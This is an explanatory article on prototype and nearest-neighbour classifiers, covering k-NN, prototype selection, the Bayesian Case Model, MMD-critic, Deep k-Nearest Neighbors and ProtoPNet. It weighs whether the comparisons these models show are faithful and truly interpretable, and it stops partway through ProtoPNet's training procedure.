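# Prototype and similarity-based classifiers, and whether they are interpretable

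## Classifying by similarity, and why it is said to explain itself

A similarity-based classifier is a computer program that sorts new items into categories by comparing them with stored examples. Given a photograph of a bird, it finds the stored images of birds, or parts of birds, that match best and outputs their species. The simplest version dates from 1951. More recently, researchers have built the same idea into neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. They say these models have an advantage over ordinary networks because a person can see why the program gave its answer by looking at the comparison that produced it. Their usual slogan is "this looks like that", and they call such models inherently interpretable. Critics reply that the program is comparing numbers computed by a network, which nobody can interpret.

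### From a photograph to a distance

A classifier is any procedure that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose the input is a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a small brown bird that is easy to confuse with its relative the Brewer's sparrow. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses such a photograph to introduce ProtoPNet, the best-known model of this family. The computer receives the picture as 150,528 numbers, with three (for red, green and blue) for each pixel in a grid of 224 rows and 224 columns. The classifier has to use those numbers to choose one of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 (CUB), the collection of bird photographs on which researchers test most of these models.

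The classifier's rule is learned from examples rather than written by hand. Programmers assemble a training set of photographs labeled with the correct species, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier until its labels mostly agree with the correct ones. They then test it on photographs not used in training. A neural network is a classifier, or part of one, made of a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network is often accurate but almost always hard to interpret, because someone can look at every weight and still have no idea why the output was "clay-colored sparrow".

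To compare two photographs, a program needs a measure of how far apart they are. Current systems compare embeddings rather than pixels, because shifting the sparrow slightly to the left changes a great many of the photograph's 150,528 numbers but not the species. A network called the backbone turns an image, or part of it, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The space of all such lists is the latent space. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the backbone turns the sparrow photograph into a seven-by-seven grid, and each cell holds an embedding of 128, 256 or 512 numbers for roughly one region of the picture.

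The squared distance between two embeddings is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, with the sparrow's head at (0.2, 0.9), a stored head of the same species at (0.3, 0.7) and a stored Brewer's head at (0.8, 0.4). The squared distance to the first stored head is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and to the second it is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61, so the first is the nearest neighbour. Many systems convert the distance into a similarity score, which rises as the distance falls. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the head in the new photograph scores 3.954 against a stored clay-colored head and 1.447 against a stored Brewer's head, which favours the clay-colored sparrow over Brewer's.

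### Keeping all the cases, a few of them, or learned ones

A program can keep its whole training set. To label the new sparrow, it measures the distance to every stored photograph, takes the *k* closest, and picks the most common species among them. If *k* is five, and three of the five are clay-colored and two are Brewer's, the answer is clay-colored. This is the *k*-nearest-neighbour method from 1951, which in its original form needs no training. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey that shares two authors with the ProtoPNet paper, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out that measuring so many distances is slow. They add that the nearest photograph may represent its species poorly, for example because it shows an odd pose or a juvenile, and is then a poor reason for the label.

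An obvious remedy is to have an algorithm select a few training examples that represent each class well and discard the rest. The new sparrow is then compared with only a short list of typical birds. Each of these is a prototype, a stored or learned item that stands for a class or a recurring pattern. The prototypes here are still real photographs, and selecting them does not change the distance measure if it was fixed beforehand.

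Prototypes can also be learned. An early method, learning vector quantization, places some prototypes in the space and goes through the training examples one at a time. It moves the nearest prototype closer to the example if they belong to the same class, and farther away if they don't. Newer neural versions change the space as well as the prototypes, because training adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, so that clay-colored sparrows land near clay-colored sparrow prototypes and far from those of other species. Many of these models, including ProtoPNet, learn part-prototypes, which stand for part of an image, such as a head or a wing bar. Rudin and colleagues explain the appeal with a strawberry cheesecake recipe, which resembles a plain cheesecake recipe in one part and a strawberry pancake recipe in another. Comparing the whole recipe with either one would miss these partial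 resemblances.

It may look as though nearest neighbours escape any worry about learned spaces. They do so only while somebody has fixed the distance in advance. There is a line of work that keeps the neighbours but learns the distance, by shrinking it between examples of the same class and stretching it between examples of different classes. Rudin and colleagues show that this amounts to learning an embedding. Let φ be the function that turns an input *x* into its embedding. The learned distance between two inputs is then

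d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance between their embeddings. So a neighbour found with a learned distance and a prototype learned along with a backbone are in the same position. In both cases training has decided what counts as close, and it did so in order to get the labels right.

### Prototypes and exemplars in psychology

The vocabulary of prototypes predates prototype networks. A long tradition held that a category is defined by a set of features that all its members share and nothing else has. In the 1970s the psychologist Rosch argued in *Principles of Categorization* that people can do without such definitions and think of a category through its clearest cases. She cited evidence that people agree closely on how good an example something is, even when they dispute the category's boundaries, and that they confirm membership faster for typical members.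 English speakers will also call a penguin "technically" a bird, but not a robin. She and a colleague found that typical members share many attributes with the rest of their category and few with rival categories, which is close to what the training of a prototype network aims for.

Rosch also set a limit on her findings that is easy to miss when borrowing them. She used "prototype" to mean the members of a category that people rate as its clearest cases, and she called talk of "the" prototype of a natural category "a convenient grammatical fiction". Her results constrain theories of how the mind sorts things, but they are not such a theory themselves. Other psychologists proposed one in which people form an impression of a category's average member and judge new items by their distance from it.

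Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item using only the particular remembered cases it brings to mind by resemblance, and not an average, even if they have formed one. The probability of calling a bird a clay-colored sparrow is its total similarity to the remembered clay-colored sparrows, divided by its total similarity to all the remembered birds. The similarity of two items is a product across their features, where each matching feature contributes 1 and each differing feature contributes some number *s* between 0 and 1. A bird that differs from one remembered sparrow in a single feature and from another in three has a total similarity of *s* + *s*³, whereas a bird that differs from both in two features has 2*s*². If *s* is 0.5, these totals are 0.625 and 0.5, so a close match and a distant one together outweigh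 two middling ones. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, this exemplar theory fitted people's choices better than rivals that add up the evidence from separate features, including prototype theory.

Multiplication also means that a single difference can bring the whole product down to nearly nothing. Medin and Schaffer illustrate this with a shop mannequin, which resembles a human being in almost every visible respect, yet nobody classifies it as one because it is not alive. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky turned the theory into a geometrical one in 1986. *The generalized context model* (2012) describes his version, in which remembered examples are points in a psychological space and similarity falls with distance. Similarity also varies with context, so people may judge a human and a mannequin very alike when the context stresses bodily form, and very unlike when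 it stresses being alive.

That nearly describes nearest neighbours in a latent space, but the two spaces are built differently. Users of Nosofsky's model often begin by studying which items people find similar, and place the points accordingly. The backbone of a prototype network gets no such information. Chen and colleagues train theirs on species labels alone, with no marking of heads or wings, and any arrangement of the space that separates the species will satisfy the training procedure, even if a person would group things differently. Psychology therefore gives some reason to expect that people will find explanation by example natural, but no reason to think that a network's neighbours are the ones a person would pick.

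### Explanations from outside and from inside

Most methods for explaining neural networks are post-hoc, meaning that they produce an explanation after training that the model does not itself use to compute its output. A common kind is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered to the output. For the sparrow, it might highlight the head. Rudin and colleagues compare this to an estate agent who says only that a house's price comes from its roof and backyard. A better agent would present comparable houses, show how their roofs and yards match this one's, and work out the price from them. Rudin and colleagues also argue that different methods often produce different saliency maps for the same network, with no way to tell which is right.

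The standard here is faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches what the model computed. If a saliency map highlights the sparrow's head when the output depended on the twigs behind it, the map is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to an ornithologist. In *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) write that post-hoc methods never reach perfect faithfulness. Rudin and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion. They point out that some post-hoc methods imitate the opaque model with a simpler one, and that if the imitation were perfect, it could replace the original. This argument works against imitations but is weaker against saliency maps, which make no predictions and so could not replace a model. The estate agent example is a better objection to saliency maps.

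Calling a model inherently interpretable means claiming that its own computation is its explanation. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model more loosely, as one that obeys constraints that make it easier for people to understand, and these constraints differ by field. For a table of medical records, the constraint might be that the model uses only a few variables. Seeing a few pixels wouldn't help anyone understand a photograph, and for photographs the constraint they recommend is reasoning from cases. They add that such models need not be less accurate, and Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of the ordinary networks they built theirs from. If that is true in general, there is little excuse for using an opaque model where the stakes are high.

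### The comparison shown is the comparison computed

The defenders' central claim, in Chen and colleagues' words, is that the explanations are "actually used during classification". A user who asks why the photograph was classified as a clay-colored sparrow gets the stored head, the matching region of the new picture and the score of 3.954, which also went into the sum that decided the species. The explanation is not an after-the-fact estimate by a second program. Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons researchers consider the model inherently interpretable: the last step is a simple weighted sum, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the model's design, but the third depends on what the model learned in training, and only experiments can establish it.

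It is unclear what the score measures. A stored head and a new head may be close in the latent space because of the stripe over the eye, the shape of the bill, the colour of the background or some unnamed mixture of these, and the score would be 3.954 in every case. Elhadri and colleagues say that such a score lacks clear semantics, and that prototypes sometimes respond strongly to regions that look to people like something else.

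Chen and colleagues address this point in a single sentence, writing that a high score means some region of the image lies close to the prototype in the latent space, and that the region therefore contains a similar concept. The closeness follows from the definition of the score, but the similarity of concept depends on the backbone, and their training method encourages it but does not guarantee it.

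Rudin and colleagues divide the work into extracting features from the image and combining them into a prediction, and they grant that a person may be unable to fully follow the extraction. They argue that a person can still check by eye that the model has picked out a recognisable feature. The main dispute is perhaps over how useful this check is. Someone who compares two sparrow heads side by side will see a likeness and probably assume that the score reflects it. They can catch a glaring mismatch, but when the two patches do look alike, they cannot tell by looking which of the likenesses affected the score.

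So a model can display its true scores and still leave its user mistaken about the reason for its output. An explanation can also be faithful but useless, as a printout of every weight in the backbone would be to an ornithologist. Three questions therefore apply to the cases that follow. The first is whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that the displayed patches and scores account for the output. The second is whether people can use it, for instance to predict the model's answer or notice when it is wrong. The third is whether showing a neighbour counts as transparency if nobody can say what made it a neighbour.

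## Nearest neighbours and selected examples

Explaining a label by a neighbour is problematic even in the simplest similarity-based classifier, the *k*-nearest-neighbour rule, which contains no neural network. The rule uses a table of labelled cases, a whole number *k* and a measure of distance. It outputs the most common label among the *k* stored cases closest to the new one. If *k* is 1, a single stored case seems to explain the answer.

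### Changing the distance changes the neighbour

Suppose a clinic records each breast lump's width in centimetres and a score from 0 to 1 for how irregular its border is. A new lump has the values (0.5, 0.5). The clinic has two earlier cases on file. Case A, at (0.4, 0.5), was benign, and case B, at (0.5, 0.7), was malignant. A differs from the new lump only in width, at a distance of 0.10, and B differs only in border score, at a distance of 0.20. With *k* = 1, the program outputs "benign" and gives case A as the reason.

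If every width is multiplied by 3, the new lump moves to (1.5, 0.5), A to (1.2, 0.5) and B to (1.5, 0.7). A is now 0.30 away and B is still 0.20 away, so the program outputs "malignant", even though the lumps themselves haven't changed. Any factor above 2 would have changed the output. A clerk could introduce such a factor by accident by recording widths in millimetres instead of centimetres, which multiplies them by 10.

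"This lump is benign because it is most like case A" is an incomplete reason. The full reason is that the lump is most like case A if a tenth of a centimetre in width counts as much as a tenth of a point in border irregularity. A doctor who is told this can object that borders should count for more or less, but can't do so from the file on case A alone, because the file is the same whichever distance the program used. The distance is therefore part of the explanation. In this example it is a single factor on a single column, which anyone can read.

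The choice of distance also matters with real data. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, ran a classifier that compares new cases with selected prototypes on six small public data sets. They tried two common distances, the straight-line distance and the sum of the absolute differences between features. On a heart-disease data set with 13 features, the straight-line distance gave six prototypes and an error of 21.1% on new cases, while the sum of differences gave four prototypes and an error of 13.3%. On a data set about types of glass, switching from the straight-line distance to the sum of differences raised the error from 36.6% to 47.9%. The test sets were small, about 90 cases for the heart data, so these gaps are rough. Still, the choice of distance would have changed the list of typical patients shown to a user of the heart classifier,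 and few users would think to ask about it.

### Choosing prototypes by covering

Bien and Tibshirani mainly wanted a short list of real examples that would give a specialist a good sense of a whole data set. They proposed making classifiers readable by keeping few cases, whereas statisticians had mostly tried to do so by keeping few variables.

Their method treats the choice as a covering problem. Fix a radius ε and draw a ball of that radius around each prototype. A prototype covers every training case inside its ball. The prototypes for "benign" should cover as many benign cases as possible and as few malignant ones as possible, and there should not be many of them. The method looks for the set of prototypes with the lowest total cost:

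cost = Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes)

For each training case *i*, ξᵢ is 1 if no prototype of its own class lies within ε of it, and 0 otherwise. The value ηᵢ is the number of prototypes of other classes within ε of the case. The last term adds λ for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to one divided by the number of training cases, which is so small that the term only matters when sets of prototypes cover the data equally well.

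Finding the optimal set is NP-hard, meaning that no known procedure solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Bien and Tibshirani therefore prefer an approximation that adds one prototype at a time. The program tries each training case as the next prototype, counts the cases of its own class it would newly cover, and subtracts λ and the number of cases of other classes it would cover. A candidate that would newly cover ten benign cases but also three malignant ones scores about 7. One that would newly cover eight benign cases and no malignant ones scores about 8, so the program adds it first. It stops when no candidate scores above zero. Exact solutions may be easier to find now than in 2011. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites analyses in which solvers for problems of this general kind became between a thousand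 and a million times faster after the early 2000s, because both algorithms and hardware improved.

The main test used 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American postal codes. Bien and Tibshirani measured distance with an existing method that discounts the thickness and orientation of the strokes, since neither affects which digit somebody wrote. People designed this measure and can state the reason for it, though it resembles a learned one. The first prototype the program chose was a "1" that covered 986 images of ones and four images of other digits. The most accurate version kept only 7 of the 1,005 ones as prototypes, compared with 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos. A reader can learn something about the data from these counts, because people write ones in much the same way but vary more in how they write twos.

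That version mislabeled 2.49% of the test images, while the nearest-neighbour rule with all 7,291 images mislabeled 3.09%. Bien and Tibshirani acknowledge that picking the best result on the test images makes their method look better, although they got errors similar to the plain rule's over a wide range of ε. The length of the list matters more for interpretability. The most accurate version kept 3,372 prototypes, and after the first 458 every further prototype covered only itself. These extra prototypes add nothing to anyone's understanding of how people write digits, yet the error kept falling as Bien and Tibshirani lowered λ to admit more of them. They print the first 88 prototypes in a figure that a person could study in a few minutes, but the most accurate version needed nearly forty times as many.

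Earlier methods for reducing the number of stored cases in a nearest-neighbour classifier tend to keep those near the boundary between classes. A handwritten seven that could pass for a one helps fix that boundary, but it is a poor example of a seven. Bien and Tibshirani's method leaves out such cases where it can, which seems right for a tool meant to inform specialists. However, they report only error rates, and no test of whether specialists learned anything from the prototypes.

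### Prototypes with the features that matter

The balls in the covering method use one distance for the whole data set, but people often compare more selectively. Someone who shares our taste in horror films is a good guide to horror films, whatever cartoons they like. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) use this example in *The Bayesian Case Model* to motivate a method that lists, for each prototype, the features on which similarity to it matters.

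Their program sorts cases into clusters without using labels. Each cluster has a prototype, which is one of the actual cases, and a yes-or-no mark for every feature. The program searches for clusters, prototypes and marks that fit the data well under a probability model of how the data could have arisen.

Within a cluster, every possible value of a feature starts with a weight of λ (a different quantity from the λ in the covering method). If the feature is marked, the prototype's own value gets the weight λ(1 + *c*) instead. In an illustration with cartoon faces, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and *c* to 50. With these settings, if a marked feature can be red, blue or yellow and the prototype is red, the weights are 51, 1 and 1, so on average 51/53, or about 96%, of the cluster's values for that feature will be red. Without the mark, all three weights are 1 and the prototype's colour has no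 influence. One of the clusters in the illustration consists of green, square faces. A reader can tell from just one such face and the marks on "colour" and "shape" that the eyes and mouth do not define the cluster.

From a collection of recipes, the program chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as a prototype and marked beer, chili powder and tomato. On handwritten digits, some of the marked pixels were blank, which makes sense because a seven differs from a nine partly in having no ink where the nine has its loop. In the example of the lumps, the doctor would learn roughly what she needed to know about the comparison from seeing "border" marked and "width" unmarked.

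Kim and colleagues tested the method on 24 people, who each answered 16 questions. For each question, participants saw the ingredients of a recipe, without its name or instructions, and chose which of four to six clusters it belonged to. For half the questions, they saw each cluster as the ingredients of its prototype. For the other half, they saw its most important ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that describes a cluster by the probability of each feature. Kim and colleagues matched the lengths of the two kinds of list, and half the participants started with each kind. People chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with the LDA lists, a difference far too large to be due to chance. They took about the same time with both, 32 seconds a question on average. They expressed no clear preference, so they apparently did not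 notice that they did better with the prototypes.

This is decent evidence that a whole recipe conveys a cluster better than a list of its most common ingredients. It is not evidence that the marks help, because Kim and colleagues showed the prototypes without them. The participants also only had to recognise clusters, not explain or predict a classifier's decision.

To classify a case, the program calculates how strongly the case belongs to each cluster and passes these weights to a separate, ordinary classifier, such as a support vector machine, which learns to turn them into a label. *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018), which presents a rival case-based method for predicting health outcomes, objects that the weights are not directly interpretable because the prototypes they refer to are not fixed. A user can therefore read the prototypes and the marks and still have trouble seeing how they lead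 to a label.

### Adding the cases that do not fit

Someone who has seen only typical cases will probably think a class more uniform than it is. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone are rarely sufficient for this reason. Their method, MMD-critic, adds what they call criticisms, which are cases that the prototypes represent badly. (Been Kim is also the first author of the Bayesian Case Model.)

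The method relies on a similarity score that is 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Jitkrittum (2017), in seminar slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, sets out the formulas. To choose prototypes, the program looks for a set with a high value of

2 × (average similarity between all the cases and the prototypes) − (average similarity among the prototypes).

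The first part favours prototypes that resemble much of the data, and the second penalises near-duplicates. The program then computes for every remaining case *x*

*f*(*x*) = (average similarity of *x* to all the cases) − (average similarity of *x* to the prototypes).

It picks as criticisms the cases where *f* is furthest from zero in either direction, with an extra term that favours variety among them. Suppose one dog in ten in a set of spaniel photographs wears a costume, but no prototype does. A costumed spaniel might have an average similarity of 0.10 to the whole set and 0.01 to the prototypes, so *f* is 0.09. A plain spaniel might score 0.40 on both, so *f* is 0.

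Kim and colleagues ran the method on photographs of dog breeds. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costume. They compared the photographs using embeddings of 2,048 numbers from a neural network, so nobody had chosen the distance by hand.

They also ran a pilot study with the same collection of photographs. They defined a method as interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results, and measured both accuracy and speed. Each question showed six groups of one kind of animal, for instance red foxes and kit foxes, along with a new photograph that belonged in one of the groups. Four men took part. Each answered 21 questions, of which the first three were for practice, and each worked under all four conditions. The paper's results, as Jitkrittum reproduces them, were:

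| What the participants saw | Correct answers | Standard deviation | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 20 points | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 41 points | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen photographs | 55% | 38 points | 1.31 |
| 100 photographs per species | 56% | 33 points | 1.86 |

With criticisms, participants were 12.5 points more accurate and took about 20 seconds longer per question. With four people and standard deviations this large, the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The gap between selected and unselected photographs is wider and would more plausibly hold up in a larger study. Kim and colleagues call the study preliminary.

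Its design also doesn't rule out that people might have done as well with criticisms chosen at random, as one referee remarks in NIPS's published reviews of *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016). Another referee says that the method for choosing criticisms looks like a way of finding outliers, and that Kim and colleagues should have compared it with existing ones. The formula for *f* partly addresses this objection. A photograph unlike any other in a large set has almost no similarity to the data or to the prototypes, so its *f* is close to zero, while *f* is high for groups that the prototypes have missed. The term for variety may still bring in some outliers, though, and only a comparison with existing outlier methods would show how much the two approaches differ in practice.

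### Neighbours inside a neural network

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applies the nearest-neighbour rule at every layer of a neural network that has been trained in the ordinary way. Each layer turns the numbers from the previous layer into new ones, so every layer produces its own embedding of the input. The program stores the embeddings of all the training images at each layer. For a new image, it finds the 75 training images at each layer whose embeddings are closest, as measured by the angle between embeddings. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) notes that this measure is equivalent to straight-line distance once all embeddings have the same length.

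The labels of all these neighbours decide the output. Suppose a network for handwritten digits has three layers, which makes 225 neighbours in total, and 200 of them are threes. The other 25 count against the label "3". The program compares this count with those for a calibration set of labelled images not used in training, which contains 750 images in the digit experiments. If 300 of these images have at least 25 neighbours against their own correct label, the label "3" gets the value 300/750, or 0.40. The program computes this value for every label and outputs the label with the highest value. It reports that value as the prediction's credibility, which is low when the training data offer little support for any label.

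On three data sets, the procedure's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the plain network's, slightly lower on handwritten digits and slightly higher on house numbers and traffic signs. Its main benefit is in recognising unfamiliar inputs. When Papernot and McDaniel gave the handwritten-digit network pictures of letters, the plain network assigned its answers an average probability of 33%, while the average credibility was 6%. For a house-number network given pictures of animals and objects, the figures were 52% and 15%. They also searched the test sets for images where the program's answer had high credibility but differed from the official label. In the examples they print, the official label was wrong or the image was ambiguous.

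Papernot and McDaniel say the method is also more interpretable by design, because people can look at the neighbouring images. They support this with a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a widely used network labels "basketball". Earlier researchers had cited the photograph as an example of bias over skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten training images of basketball whose embeddings in the last hidden layer were closest to the photograph's. These showed seven black and three white players, generally with a ball in the air similar in colour to the football. When they cropped the football out of the photograph, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players dressed in white, on green lawns, with a hand raised. They conclude that the ball contributed to the first prediction, perhaps along with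 skin colour.

A glance at the tennis players suggests that the lawn played a role, which nobody would have guessed from the network's weights. But the neighbours suggested several other reasons equally well, including skin colour, clothes and the position of the arms. Cropping the image gave some evidence for the ball, and anyone could do that without looking at neighbours. The demonstration also differs from the full method, in which the neighbours determine the label. Here the "basketball" label came from the network's ordinary output, and the program searched for neighbours only among images with that label. The neighbours therefore explain the label after the fact and could not have revealed that other classes were closer.

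A person can no longer read the distance. In the example of the lumps, it depended on one factor on one named column. Here it is computed from the outputs of whole layers, and the first layers in Papernot and McDaniel's networks produce tens of thousands of numbers per image. Each of these numbers acts somewhat like the factor of 3 on the width, but none has a name. As with the two sparrow heads, a user can see that the images are close but not in what respect. The section "Whether explanation by neighbours is transparency" covers whether such a classifier can count as transparent.

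One of Papernot and McDaniel's security experiments suggests that the learned distance partly matches what people see. They attacked their own method by making small changes to images so that the first-layer embeddings would match those of a different digit. With the amount of change they allowed, the attack succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70% of the house numbers. In the successful cases they print, however, the digit had also become ambiguous or turned into the wrong digit for a human reader. This is their own reading of a page of pictures, and the attack targeted the first layer, which responds to simple patterns. It is weak evidence about the last hidden layer, where the basketball players were neighbours.

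### Prototypes for tables

Tables have one advantage over photographs because every column has a name. Many of the most accurate classifiers for tables are forests of decision trees. A decision tree puts a case through yes-or-no tests on the columns, such as whether the width is above 0.45, until the case reaches an end point called a leaf. A forest combines the outputs of many such trees. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) describes a line of work that uses a forest to measure similarity. The similarity of two cases is the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf, so a pair that shares a leaf in 80 trees out of 100 would have a similarity of 0.8.

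This removes the problem of units. If the clinic multiplied its widths by 3 and trained the forest again, the thresholds would also triple and the same cases would still share leaves. It also means that training determines the distance, as in a neural network, although a patient reader could list the tests that two cases have in common.

Karolczak and Stefanowski's earlier method, from 2024, selects real cases as prototypes so that every training case is close to at least one under this measure. It chooses the number of prototypes automatically. The prototypes are a post-hoc explanation, since the forest does not use them to make predictions. A user sees the prototype nearest to the new case, and the designers check how often its label matches the forest's.

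Rows with many columns are hard to compare by eye, so the new method highlights the columns to look at. It scores how much each column contributed to the forest's output, once for the new case and once for its nearest prototype. In the version that Karolczak and Stefanowski illustrate, it normalises the two scores for each column, multiplies them together, and keeps the columns where the product is above average. In their example, the forest predicts an apple's quality from seven columns. The products are 0.51 for ripeness, 0.27 for sweetness, 0.18 for size, and at most 0.02 each for weight, crunchiness, juiciness and acidity. The average is 0.14, so the user sees ripeness, sweetness and size highlighted for both the new apple and its prototype.

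The highlighting resembles the marks in the Bayesian Case Model, but those marks are part of the model, while the highlights come from a separate scoring method such as SHAP, which estimates each column's contribution to a prediction. If the scores are unfaithful, the highlighting is too. A highlighted column mattered for both apples, but they may not have similar values in it. The normalisation also squares the scores, which removes their sign, so a column could be highlighted even if it counted in favour of one apple and against the other.

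Karolczak and Stefanowski had published a preliminary version in 2025. That year they also adapted part-by-part comparison for medical laboratory tests, which required a specialised neural network, whereas the 2026 method works with existing forests. They also changed how prototypes are selected so that different prototypes would highlight different columns. On six data sets, the nearest-prototype rule still agreed with the forest at least as closely as before. This test measured how well the prototypes imitate the forest, not whether people reason better with three highlighted columns than with seven plain ones.

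## How ProtoPNet names a bird by comparing its parts

Papernot and McDaniel looked for neighbours inside a network that had been trained without using them, whereas ProtoPNet makes the comparison part of the network. ProtoPNet developed from an earlier model whose prototypes represented whole images and could be visualised only with a second network.

### Prototypes that needed a decoder

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a network with 15 prototypes to recognise handwritten digits. An encoder turns the 784 pixels of an image into a list of 40 numbers, called an embedding. Each prototype is also a list of 40 numbers. The network computes the squared distance from the embedding to each prototype. For each of the ten digits, it multiplies these distances by that digit's weights and adds up the products. It outputs the digit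 with the highest total.

A large distance means little resemblance, so a strongly negative weight links a prototype to a digit. For example, one prototype looks like an 8 and has a weight of −20.45 for "8". An image close to this prototype loses hardly any points for "8", but the loss grows quickly with distance.

Nobody can see a digit in a list of 40 numbers. Li and colleagues therefore trained a decoder, a second network that turns embeddings back into pictures, and ran the prototypes through it. This only works if the prototypes lie close to the embeddings of real images, so the training procedure minimises a cost with four parts:

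cost = E + 0.05 R + 0.05 R₁ + 0.05 R₂

E is the classification error, and R measures how much the decoder's pictures differ from the originals. R₁ is the average squared distance from a prototype to the nearest training embedding, and R₂ is the average squared distance from a training embedding to the nearest prototype. Li and colleagues tested R₁ and R₂ on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle. The decoded prototypes did not look like real images without R₁, and some of them looked very similar to one another without R₂.

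The model was about as accurate on these simple pictures as an ordinary network without the decoder and prototypes. It labelled 99.22% of the test digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for the ordinary network, and 93.5% of the cars, compared with 94.2%. All the car prototypes came out in the same average colour, which suggests the network had learned to ignore colour, since a car's colour has nothing to do with its angle.

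One of the digit prototypes shows why a picture alone can mislead. It looks like a 2, but its weight is −2.69 for "2", −4.82 for "7" and −4.14 for "8", so it matters more for sevens and eights than for twos. Li and colleagues suggest that it would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden and like an 8 if two of its ends were joined. That may be right, but a reader would think of it only after seeing the weights. They claim only that the model lets a person "partially trace the path of classification".

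Li, Chen and Rudin from this group also worked on ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic pictures when the training images are natural photographs. They removed the decoder and required every prototype to be the embedding of a piece of a training photograph, so that the piece can serve as the prototype's picture. They also let prototypes stand for parts of images instead of whole images.

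Older systems, known as "bag of visual words" models, also compared pieces of photographs with a learned stock of pieces. People designed the features by hand, and the programs learned the stock in a separate step. ProtoPNet learns the features and the stock together.

### From a photograph to 2,000 scores

ProtoPNet's backbone is an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, plus two small added layers. It produces a seven-by-seven grid of embeddings, and each of the 49 cells corresponds to a square of roughly 32 by 32 pixels in the image. The last layer keeps every number in an embedding between 0 and 1.

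The model has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, or 2,000 in all. A prototype has the same length as the embedding of one cell, so the program can compare it with every cell in the grid. That makes 98,000 squared distances for one photograph. The program turns each of them into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d² is the squared distance, log is the natural logarithm, and ε is a small constant. Without it, the score would be infinite for a perfect match, and *This Looks Like Those* (2023), which extends ProtoPNet, explains that ε is there to avoid numerical overflow. If ε is 0.0001, the formula gives these scores:

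| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.10 |

When a patch closely matches a prototype, making the squared distance between them ten times smaller adds about 2.2 points to the similarity score. The score hardly changes among poor matches, so a very poor match scores almost the same as a moderately poor one.

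Chen and colleagues illustrate the model with a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scores 6.499 against a stored head of the same species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. To recover the squared distance from a score *s*, one can rearrange the formula:

d² = (1 − ε eˢ) / (eˢ − 1)

With ε at 0.0001, the head's squared distance from its prototype is about 0.0014, and the wing's is about 0.012. The exact value of ε matters little. No score can exceed log(1/ε), so a score of 6.499 requires ε to be below about 0.0015, and lowering ε to 0.00001 would only raise the head's squared distance to 0.0015.

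The wing's squared distance is therefore almost nine times the head's, although its score is only about a third lower. If the embeddings have 128 numbers, a squared distance of 0.0014 means that corresponding numbers in the two head embeddings typically differ by about 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference is only meaningful in comparison with the distances of other patches from the same model, because training arranged the space to produce such close matches and nobody has an independent scale for judging them.

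### From scores to a species

Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for every cell. The program keeps only each prototype's highest score, which leaves 2,000 scores for the photograph. The woodpecker's 6.499 is the score of the cell that best matched the head prototype.

The program then computes a total for each species by multiplying the scores by weights and adding the results. At the start of training, a species' own ten prototypes have a weight of 1. With these weights, the head and the wing would contribute 10.891 points to "red-bellied woodpecker", and the other eight prototypes of that species would add their own scores. The program turns the 200 totals into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each total and dividing by the sum of the results. If one species' total is three points higher than another's, its probability is about 20 times as high.

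This last step is easy to follow. Given the scores and weights, a person with a calculator could work out the total for one species in a minute or two and see which prototype contributed most. They could also trace a wrong answer to, say, a single high score for a wing.

Keeping only the highest score discards some information that she would use herself. The sum doesn't record where in the photograph each match was, so nothing checks that the head and wing are in sensible positions relative to each other. It also doesn't record how many cells matched. Elhadri and colleagues list the missing relations between parts and the inability to count among the limits of part-prototype models in general. Neither is likely to matter much for telling apart birds that all have one head and two wings.

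### Shaping the space

Training has three stages, which the program can repeat. In the first, it adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together to reduce this cost:

cost = classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

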